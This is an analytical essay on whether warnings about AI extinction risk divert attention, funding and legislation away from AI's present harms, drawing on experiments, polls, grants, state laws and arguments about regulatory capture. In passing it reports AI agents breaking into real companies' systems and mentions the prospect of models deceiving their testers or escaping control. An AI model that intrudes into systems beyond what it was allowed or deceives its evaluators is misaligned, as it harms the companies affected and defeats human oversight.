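Let A be the total attention that people give to harms from AI, present and future, and let d be the share that goes to distant risk. Present harms then receive:

P = A × (1 − d)

For example, newspapers might publish 100 articles a month about harms from AI, 90 on present harms and 10 on distant risk. If the total grows to 300, split evenly, present harms get 150 articles. Their share has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the number of articles about them has risen by two-thirds. If the total had stayed at 100, the same change in shares would have cut the number from 90 to 50.

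Critics and defenders can disagree about the same newspapers because critics look at the share of coverage that present harms receive, while defenders look at the number of articles about them. If distant risk's share of coverage rises from d₀ to d₁, present harms get less coverage than before unless the total grows by a factor of at least (1 − d₀) / (1 − d₁). For a rise from 10% to 50%, this factor is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so total coverage has to grow by 80% to keep coverage of present harms constant. If distant risk's share rose to 90% instead, the total would have to grow ninefold.

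A rise from 90 articles on present harms to 150 still doesn't prove that talk of extinction did no damage, because the number might have risen further without it. If ChatGPT alone would have raised total coverage to 200 articles, with 10% on distant risk, present harms would have had 180 articles, and talk of extinction reduced that number by 30. But if total coverage would otherwise have stayed at 100, with the same 10% on distant risk, talk of extinction brought present harms 60 extra articles. Nobody can observe what coverage would have been, so trends alone can't settle the matter, and researchers have also run experiments.

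The need for attention can also grow. If the number of people harmed by AI doubles while coverage of those harms grows by two-thirds, there is less coverage per victim.

Geopolitical rivalry also competes with present harms for attention. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that discussion often shifts to hypothetical machines and geopolitical rivalry, leaving discrimination, opaque decisions and corporate power in the background. If so, a fall in attention to bias might be due more to competition between the United States and China than to fear of extinction.

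The distraction argument is more plausible for summits and committee hearings than for the total amount of news. A summit has a fixed length, so discussing distant risk leaves less time for present harms. A front page is also limited, with room for only a few stories. But news sites can publish more articles, and a frightening subject can attract donors who had never given money to anything connected with AI.

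Some safety advocates make the opposite complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that smaller, modern issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics had made the distraction argument mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that academics had rarely examined it. They rebuilt it as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

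- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI corporations frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract follows from the two premises, so the argument succeeds if both are true. The team asked three questions about each effect.

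| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since investment could support work on both kinds of harm |
| Executives dominate policy discussion | Partly: they are prominent, but academics and civil society take part too | Probably not; executives have long had such influence in other industries | Lobbying for self-regulation could, but companies do that anyway |
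| Companies frame discussion around the future | Limited evidence | Probably not; OpenAI seemed to restrict discussion of all harms | To some extent, if companies spoke only of future systems and played down current harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | The evidence suggests otherwise: California and the Biden administration acted on current harms | The evidence suggests otherwise: California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

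Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, arguing that attention to one subject doesn't always take attention from another. They accept that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, but conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported".

Several of their answers rest on weak evidence. They cite the variety of people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction to show that executives don't dominate the discussion, but a list of signatories doesn't show who gets to meet ministers. They also compare AI executives with those in the tobacco and energy industries, who dominated policy discussions too but typically played down the risks. The comparison may explain why AI executives have influence, but not why some of them use it to warn that their own product could kill everyone.

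Their main evidence about how companies talk is a single episode from February 2024. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google switched the feature off. A company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk to legislators about the future. The evidence about OpenAI is even less direct. It is a complaint that the company used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to risks, which is weak evidence of which risks its leaders choose to discuss in public.

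The political examples are all American and date from 2023 and 2024. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, but legislators had to debate and pass it first, so it may still have taken up their time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the British AI summit of 2023 emphasised existential risk. They compare it with climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison is a fair defence of specialised meetings, but it doesn't show that present harms were properly discussed elsewhere.

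The reconstruction's second premise is also too strong as written, because it requires all four effects together, whereas a critic needs only one that does serious damage. Swoboda and colleagues partly make up for this by testing each effect separately. But their list leaves out the simplest way distraction could happen, which is that a journalist, donor or reader who spends an hour on extinction has an hour less for everything else. This could happen without any investment boom, lobbying or new bill, and it is close to what The Nation describes. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, but they rely heavily on one earlier analysis of search trends, policy and funding, which they call suggestive.

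Risto Uuk, the second of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The other six work at universities, a business school or Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Uuk's job is a good reason to check the examples closely, though readers can judge the reasoning for themselves. The reasoning shows that critics had asserted a causal link between talk of distant risk and reduced attention to present harms without demonstrating it, but it does not show that no distraction occurs.

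At least one prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, who advises the *International AI Safety Report*, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He distinguishes two versions of it, one about individual people's opinions and the other about the coalitions that influence policy, and he doesn't think events have borne out either.

### Replies that deny the conflict

Price and Connelly wrote their paper in reply to the editors of Nature. They called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Neither is neutral, since Connelly directs Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price used to be its academic director. They argued that present and distant risks are connected. If algorithms that keep people addicted to their devices are worsening a mental health crisis, for example, society will be less able to deal with any other threat.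 Some near-term dangers, such as the possible use of language models to develop weapons of mass destruction, also become visible only to people who watch the newest systems closely. Price (2023) reports in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that Nature published their letter that October, under a title to the effect that AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well.

Price and Connelly also argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem would be much worse. Price and Connelly thought the editors had dismissed a possible threat to eight billion people without the expertise to rule it out. This is a good argument against ignoring extinction, but it doesn't establish how much attention extinction should get, just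 as the need to test patients with mild chest pain doesn't justify giving them all of a hospital's beds.

Other writers argue that the same work can reduce both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME in August 2023, argued that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Independent inspection is one plausible example. If a company has to let outsiders test a model before release, one team could use that access to look for racial bias and another could use it to look for signs that the model deceives its testers.

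Philosophers and policy researchers had tried to reconcile the two camps years before the Nature editorial. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum argued that a more important division runs between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. He thought the second group could work together to promote better professional norms, technical research and policy, whichever harms worried them most. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar case in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019), calling the split a mistake and asking for more attention to how the two sets of concerns are connected.

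Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone questioned the categories "near-term" and "long-term" in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They found that people use these labels for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its consequences reach, how certain those consequences are and how extreme they would be. Research on whether existing facial recognition could keep a dictatorship in power for generations deals with present technology and with long-lasting, extreme consequences. It belongs to neither camp, and an article about it could count as coverage of either. Prunkl later became one of Swoboda's co-authors.

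In *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk, such as who benefits when it gets attention. For example, a company might profit from a warning that is true. They feared that without a proper discussion of this kind, society might manage neither short-term nor long-term risks.

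*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, went furthest in connecting present harms with distant risk. A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms. Manipulation makes people distrust the news, surveillance weakens political opposition and automation unsettles the economy, and each problem makes the others harder to solve. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

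If Kasirzadeh is right, a journalist who investigates disinformation is also covering existential risk. The simple formula would then undercount attention to present harms, because it assigns each article to only one side. In the example with 300 articles, 150 concerned distant risk. If 30 of those also dealt with existing disinformation or surveillance, 180 articles would cover present harms instead of 150.

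Neither camp has to accept this reconciliation. People who expect a superintelligence to escape control within ten years may think that repairing public trust, however valuable, would do little to stop it. Whittaker could object that a biased welfare system is wrong because of what it does to the people who depend on it, not because it might also help to bring down civilisation.

Supporters of the debate can also reply that a severe AI disaster would probably worsen the harms the critics name. In a disaster that fell short of extinction, people with little money or power would have the least protection. Critics who are alarmed that a handful of companies control today's AI have more reason to be alarmed by the possibility of one of them controlling a superintelligence. An army that misuses an obedient targeting system could do far more damage with a more capable one. This reply weakens the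 idea that extinction is a concern only for the privileged. But its strength depends on how likely such a disaster is, which many critics dispute, and preventing one would not help the people whom biased hiring programs are rejecting now.

### Where the conflict is real

Even if public attention can grow, it is much harder to add skilled staff. For example, a regulator with 20 people who can test AI systems might assign 12 of them to check whether the most advanced models could escape human control. That would leave eight for all the systems that screen job applicants, approve loans and assess benefit claims. The regulator could try to recruit more, but it would be competing with AI companies that pay far better.

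Researchers face similar shortages. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference that both communities attend. Participants from all disciplines agreed that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people. They reported that the main obstacles to studies with human subjects were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less and worked less often with other disciplines. This could put research on present harms at a disadvantage, since interviews and fieldwork are among the best ways to find out how a system has hurt someone. But Bo and colleagues did not show that work on extinction had taken the money, and studies of people are also slow and expensive in many fields that do no work on extinction.

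Remedies can conflict too. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from the data used to train models, which may well reduce discrimination but would be ineffective against existential risk on some accounts of that risk. Conversely, a pause in training more powerful systems might slow the growth in energy and water use, but it would not remove biased programs already in service.

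Some measures could reduce one danger while increasing another. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outsiders can examine the model for bias and small firms can build on it without depending on a large one. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. A government that responds by licensing only a few companies to develop the most powerful systems may make those systems easier to supervise, but it may also add to the concentration of power that Whittaker considers a present harm.

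Governments may also handle severe risks in secret. Fakti reports Gebru's warning that when AI is seen only as a national security matter, officials can take decisions about it out of public debate. A security agency may have good reasons to hide how a model could help someone attack a power grid. But people already harmed by AI rely heavily on journalists, courts and open hearings, and they would lose a great deal if governments treated AI in general as a security matter.

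## What has been measured about attention, money and legislation

If talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, people might worry less about those harms, journalists might cover them less, organisations that work on them might lose grants, or bills to prevent them might fail. Researchers have tested the effect on worry in experiments. The evidence on news coverage, grants and laws is much thinner and consists of trends and comparisons.

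### What frightening headlines do to readers

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three experiments with people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice.

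One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi based the headlines on real ones but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that any difference between the groups' answers would more likely come from the subject than from the tone.

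Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. Separate questions covered whether AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The answers can change independently. For example, someone who has just read about the end of the world might think biased hiring is as likely as ever but matters less than they used to believe, which would be roughly the kind of distraction critics fear.

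The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read the headlines about extinction. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
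| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they weren't consistently less concerned about present harms. In February, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because one bad story about AI made others more believable. This effect was weaker in June.

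The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only result that critics would have predicted. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none of the effects were real. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. The June experiment found a slight rise. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is small, but the paper's title still claims slightly more than its data support.

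The impact ratings are also the hardest to interpret. In June, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is strange if they took human extinction literally. They may have used the top of the scale for anything very bad. They distinguished the risks much more clearly on the other two measures, rating AI as less capable of causing existential harm than present harms, and less likely to cause it. Even people who had just read the headlines about extinction did this.

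Emma Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The experiments can't prove that much, for several reasons.

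Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. Months of news coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. The control group had also lived through the 2023 publicity about extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of a little more talk of extinction.

A more serious problem is that the questionnaire itself reminded everyone of present harms. Someone who has forgotten about biased welfare systems may still be very concerned when a researcher asks about them, but in ordinary life nobody asks. Distraction might make people think about a problem less often without making them consider it less serious, and a rating scale can't detect that.

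Finally, the participants weren't choosing stories for a newspaper, awarding grants or drafting laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

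### Whether people have a limited amount of worry

Long before the dispute over AI, psychologists asked whether a new fear reduces old ones. Their "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that it does, because people can only worry so much. *Credible Threat*, which compares how people saw coronavirus and climate change, also calls this a "worry budget".

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test of whether a new worry displaces an old one, because it created a huge new fear almost overnight. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who responded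 can't explain the result.

Other studies found that the pandemic did reduce attention to the climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that people worried less about climate change, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it. It also cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts. The review calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed. Some of these findings are compatible with the British one, because people can talk and read less about a danger and still think it just as serious.

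Even if worry is limited, these studies give only weak support to the distraction argument. They mostly test whether an immediate danger, such as a virus or a war, makes people worry less about a more distant one. Critics of the extinction debate fear the opposite, that a distant danger will make people worry less about immediate ones. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a study of wartime Ukraine, contrasts war with climate change by how immediate, tangible and personally significant each is. By those standards, someone who has lost a job to AI can be expected to worry more about that than about superintelligence. If one of the two worries has to shrink, it will more likely be the worry about extinction. This is less clear for the many people who have not yet noticed any harm to themselves from AI, since both dangers are remote to them.

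Newspapers might have a fixed capacity even if people don't. In 1992 the communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu set out a zero-sum theory of news agendas, in which one issue can rise on the public agenda only if others fall, because media have limited space and audiences have limited time. But the issues that fall need not be present harms from AI. If an editor adds a story about extinction to a front page of ten stories, the story it replaces could be about a biased hiring program, but it is much more likely to be about a trial, a football club or a budget, because there are more of those. In the terms of the earlier formula, the total attention paid to harms from AI can grow at the expense of unrelated subjects.

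### Searches and news coverage

Swoboda and colleagues relied on an earlier analysis from late 2023. In it, an AI governance researcher who admitted to being closer to the safety camp checked whether interest in present harms had fallen after that spring's warnings. The main data were Google searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, well-known AI ethics researchers, and organisations such as the AI Now Institute.

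Searches for 11 of the 14 topics rose after existential risk became prominent. Interest in AI generally was rising too, so the analysis used a statistical model to separate the two influences. For ten topics, the estimated effect of interest in existential risk was not distinguishable from zero. The effect was positive for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and negative for "AI ethics" and copyright. The negative effect was larger for copyright, with searches falling by about 0.3 standard deviations when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation.

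This evidence is weak, as its author acknowledged. The model assumes that no hidden factor affects both kinds of search, but a new product or a court case could easily affect both. For example, if an AI company released a striking image generator, searches for copyright and for extinction might both rise, and the results could wrongly suggest that one rise influenced the other. The data also cover less than a year after the warnings began, so they make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but a slow decline could have started later.

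Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a newer comparison in October 2026. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that the news coverage of these break-ins was tiny compared with the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September and his warning about the future.

They explain the difference mainly by what makes news. Hacks happen every day, and these had done no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction is much more vivid, and safety advocates were ready to talk to journalists once an event gave them the chance. The public also learned that executives who thought a catastrophe fairly likely were still racing to build the technology. *One resignation turned the embers*, a newsletter post on the episode, gives the simpler explanation that "fear sells".

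The comparison supports the distraction argument as it applies to news and politics. Officials learn what the public is worried about partly from the news. If journalists give a prediction far more space than a documented break-in, officials will feel more pressure to respond to the prediction, even though the break-in is something definite they can investigate. This could happen even if every reader of Coxon's warning stayed just as worried about everything else, as the Zurich experiments suggest they would.

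Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison does not show that Coxon's warning took coverage away from the break-ins. The break-ins had received little attention during the summer, before he resigned, so his warning can't have caused that. Narayanan and Kapoor also gave an impression of the coverage rather than a count of articles. And the break-ins were failures of control, which safety researchers had been warning about, so the comparison is little evidence of how much attention bias or surveillance received in the same weeks. Publicity about Coxon may even have brought the break-ins to more people's notice. Quinnipiac University introduced the results of a national poll at the end of September by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

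Some displacement did occur that month, on a small scale. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a post in a weekly series on AI news, reports that everyone had begun talking about Coxon's resignation. The writer had too few days in the week to cover everything, so several developments that would normally have got their own coverage went into a general roundup, including a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A writer who already covers AI full time has no stories on other subjects to drop, so new AI stories have to replace other AI stories. The same is probably true of specialist reporters and of officials who work only on AI, which would make displacement more likely among them than among newspapers as a whole.

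### Concern is not the same as salience

Polls show that many Americans worry about extinction from AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico poll with a similar result.

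But people who say they are worried about something when a pollster raises it may not think about it otherwise. Pollsters can measure salience, or how high people rank an issue against others, by asking an open question. Gallup does this every month in *Most Important Problem*, and people may give more than one answer. In September 2026, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership, 13% named inflation and 10% named immigration. Only 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the category that would include AI, and in four of the five months from March to July the share was below 0.5%.

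That 1% includes people who were thinking of job losses or a noisy data centre, so the share who would name extinction must be smaller. Gallup dates its September poll from the first of the month, a week before Coxon resigned, so it may have missed most of his effect. A low ranking doesn't always mean that politicians ignore an issue. The environment, including climate change, also scored 1% in September, yet governments have ministries for it.

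The distraction argument is weaker when applied to the general public, because an issue that hardly anyone names can't be taking up much of the public's attention. But the same finding weakens a common reply, that warnings of extinction draw attention to every concern about AI, because AI as a whole had barely reached the list.

Concern about AI's present harms held roughly steady in polls as extinction became more prominent. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, three weeks after Coxon's thread, the figure was 53%, a difference smaller than the March poll's margin of error. Also in September, at the height of the publicity, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while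 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

Some worries about present harms grew over the longer term. The share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In an Associated Press poll cited by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Job losses and data centres were also becoming more common, so nobody knows how fast these worries would have grown without talk of extinction. But the increases rule out the simplest prediction, that people would stop caring about present harms once they had heard about extinction.

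AI ranks in the middle of people's worries in polls about the economy. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, while 48% were very concerned that people who want work can't find it. More were very concerned about prices: 73% about food and consumer goods, and 74% about petrol and energy.

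The November congressional elections were a harder test, because voters had to act on their priorities. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that large majorities did not want one built in their community. But when voters chose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, both made data centres a central part of their campaigns.

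In the March poll that Birnbaum describes, people who opposed data centres mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, which are present, local problems. Two months after the most widely reported extinction warning so far, a dispute over electricity and water was still a major factor in how people voted. That is better evidence than any answer on a ten-point scale that such warnings don't distract people from present harms, though it comes from one country and concerns a harm that affects many voters. A harm to a small group, such as people wrongly denied benefits by a faulty program, may lose attention without any national poll detecting it.

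### Grants for work on present harms

The same 2023 analysis also covered grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023 ten American foundations announced they would give more than $200 million to work focused on present harms.

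Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have made these decisions before the publicity about extinction could influence them. Later funding is better evidence. Ten foundations made their $500 million pledge to Humanity AI in October 2025, more than two years after the statement. Some of that money will go to the arts and education, but a pledge of that size is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction has ended philanthropic funding for everything else.

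The two kinds of work also draw largely on different donors, and many AI safety donors might otherwise have given the money to fight malaria or help farm animals. If Open Philanthropy had never funded AI safety, DAIR would probably not have received that money. Competition is more likely where both kinds of work depend on the same budget, such as a national science agency's. Generous grants for safety research may also attract some doctoral students who would otherwise have studied discrimination. Foundations' spending totals would not show the loss of either agency funding or students.

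### Which laws passed

The clearest loss of attention in politics was at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had said in advance that they did not mean to play down harms in these areas, and that existing international and domestic processes were better places to address them.

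That defence depends on whether those processes achieved anything, and in the United States, at least, they did for a time. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts money and legislators' attention, called the order quite comprehensive. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending its protections against bias, because he thought it held back American companies, not because he feared extinction.

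California offers the best comparison because its legislators considered both kinds of bill in the same session. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 AI bills on subjects such as sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material and digital copies of performers. He vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

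If concern about extinction had distracted California's lawmakers, one would expect the reverse. But critics can point to AB 2930, a proposal to prevent discrimination by automated decision systems, which isn't among the 17 because it died in the legislature that August. It was closer to what AI ethics researchers had been asking for than most of the bills Newsom signed. SB 1047 was the most publicised AI bill of the session and took up a great deal of legislators' and lobbyists' time, so it may have made AB 2930 harder to pass. Employers and technology companies also had reasons to oppose AB 2930 that were unrelated to extinction.

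In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a California law on catastrophic risk. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. New York enacted a similar law in December. Laws on present harms also continued to pass. Earlier that year Congress required websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. In October Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide.

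Newsom also vetoed a bill that October that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. His stated objection was that it put unfocused requirements on businesses that used even harmless tools. SB 53 placed no burden on ordinary employers, so they had little reason to fight it. These differences offer another explanation for the pattern a critic could see in a law on hypothetical catastrophes succeeding while one on a harm that workers already face failed. A law that binds a few AI developers is easier to pass than one that binds every company with a personnel department, which gives catastrophic risk an advantage in legislatures that has little to do with how much attention the public pays to it.

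## Whether respectability serves AI companies and speeds up the race

Laws on catastrophic risk bind only a few large AI developers, and some critics suspect that those developers want such laws. Bristow and colleagues listed ways that talk of extinction could benefit technology companies. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, which helps them attract publicity and investment. Frightened regulators may decide that only the companies can protect the public, and so give executives more influence. A company can also call for strict rules on future machines while avoiding rules on the products it already sells. If this is right, academics and charities who warn of extinction may serve corporate interests without meaning to.

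Other critics fear that warnings about superintelligence will encourage rival companies and governments to try to build it first. Each of these arguments depends on a series of causal steps, some of which may not happen. For example, a warning might make a product sound powerful without increasing its sales, and an executive might ask for regulation and then fight every bill.

### Does doom sell?

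Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that can't do what their sellers promise, describes it as criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. Suppose a company says its software can read people's emotions, and a critic warns that governments will use it to manipulate whole populations. The critic has accepted the company's claim that the software works and objects only to its effects. According to the paper, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act made this mistake by concentrating on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to the harm such software really does.

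Warnings of extinction can work the same way. Prospect observes that AI's boosters and doomers both proclaim its awesome power, and Salon calls executives' talk of a machine escaping control partly an "investor pitch". But Vinsel was criticising academics and journalists as much as companies. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained again in 2024 that progressive scholars who decry technology's harms often study inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

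There is little evidence that investors respond to warnings. Swoboda and colleagues found no such evidence, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment boom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company can make that claim without mentioning extinction, and investors can believe it without believing the warnings, although both assume that AI will do most of what people do.

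Customers and voters seem to dislike AI that frightens them. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who favour light regulation, planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI. The group had millions of dollars to spend on persuasion, and had evidently concluded that AI's power was a poor selling point.

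Much of the industry also plays the danger down. Prominent sceptics include Yann LeCun, Jensen Huang and Nick Clegg, who, as Swoboda and colleagues note, doubted what he saw as speculative predictions when he was Meta's president of global affairs. Huang's company sells the chips and gains from almost any enthusiasm for AI, so he would have good reason to talk of doom if it increased sales. Jacob Coxon complained that executives sounded calmer in public than in private, which is the opposite of what they would do if they were using doom as advertising.

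Warnings probably help with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many people joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He presents this as a way to spread good behaviour, but a reputation for worrying about risk also helps Anthropic hire engineers whom its rivals want, which is a commercial advantage whether or not anyone planned it.

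### Rules that only large firms can meet

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year in tests and paperwork. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might welcome such a law and try to frighten legislators into passing it.

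Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Ng has an interest too, since he runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

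*AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Nation discussed Sacks alongside the radical left-wing writer Richard Seymour, who also thinks that exaggerating the threat serves the companies.

Two predictions that follow from Ng and Sacks's view do not fit the evidence very well: that the companies that warn of extinction would support binding rules, and that those rules would burden small firms most.

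California's two main bills on catastrophic risk largely spared small firms. The vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the example above, a company just over that threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance. Open-source developers had a better complaint about an early draft of SB 1047. It would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. The bill's sponsor later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but Ng still opposed the bill.

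OpenAI has mostly called for regulation in general while resisting specific rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did Google and Meta, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it endorsed SB 53.

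### Where the money went

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. Congress dropped the provision after members of both parties objected, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over "onerous" AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026).

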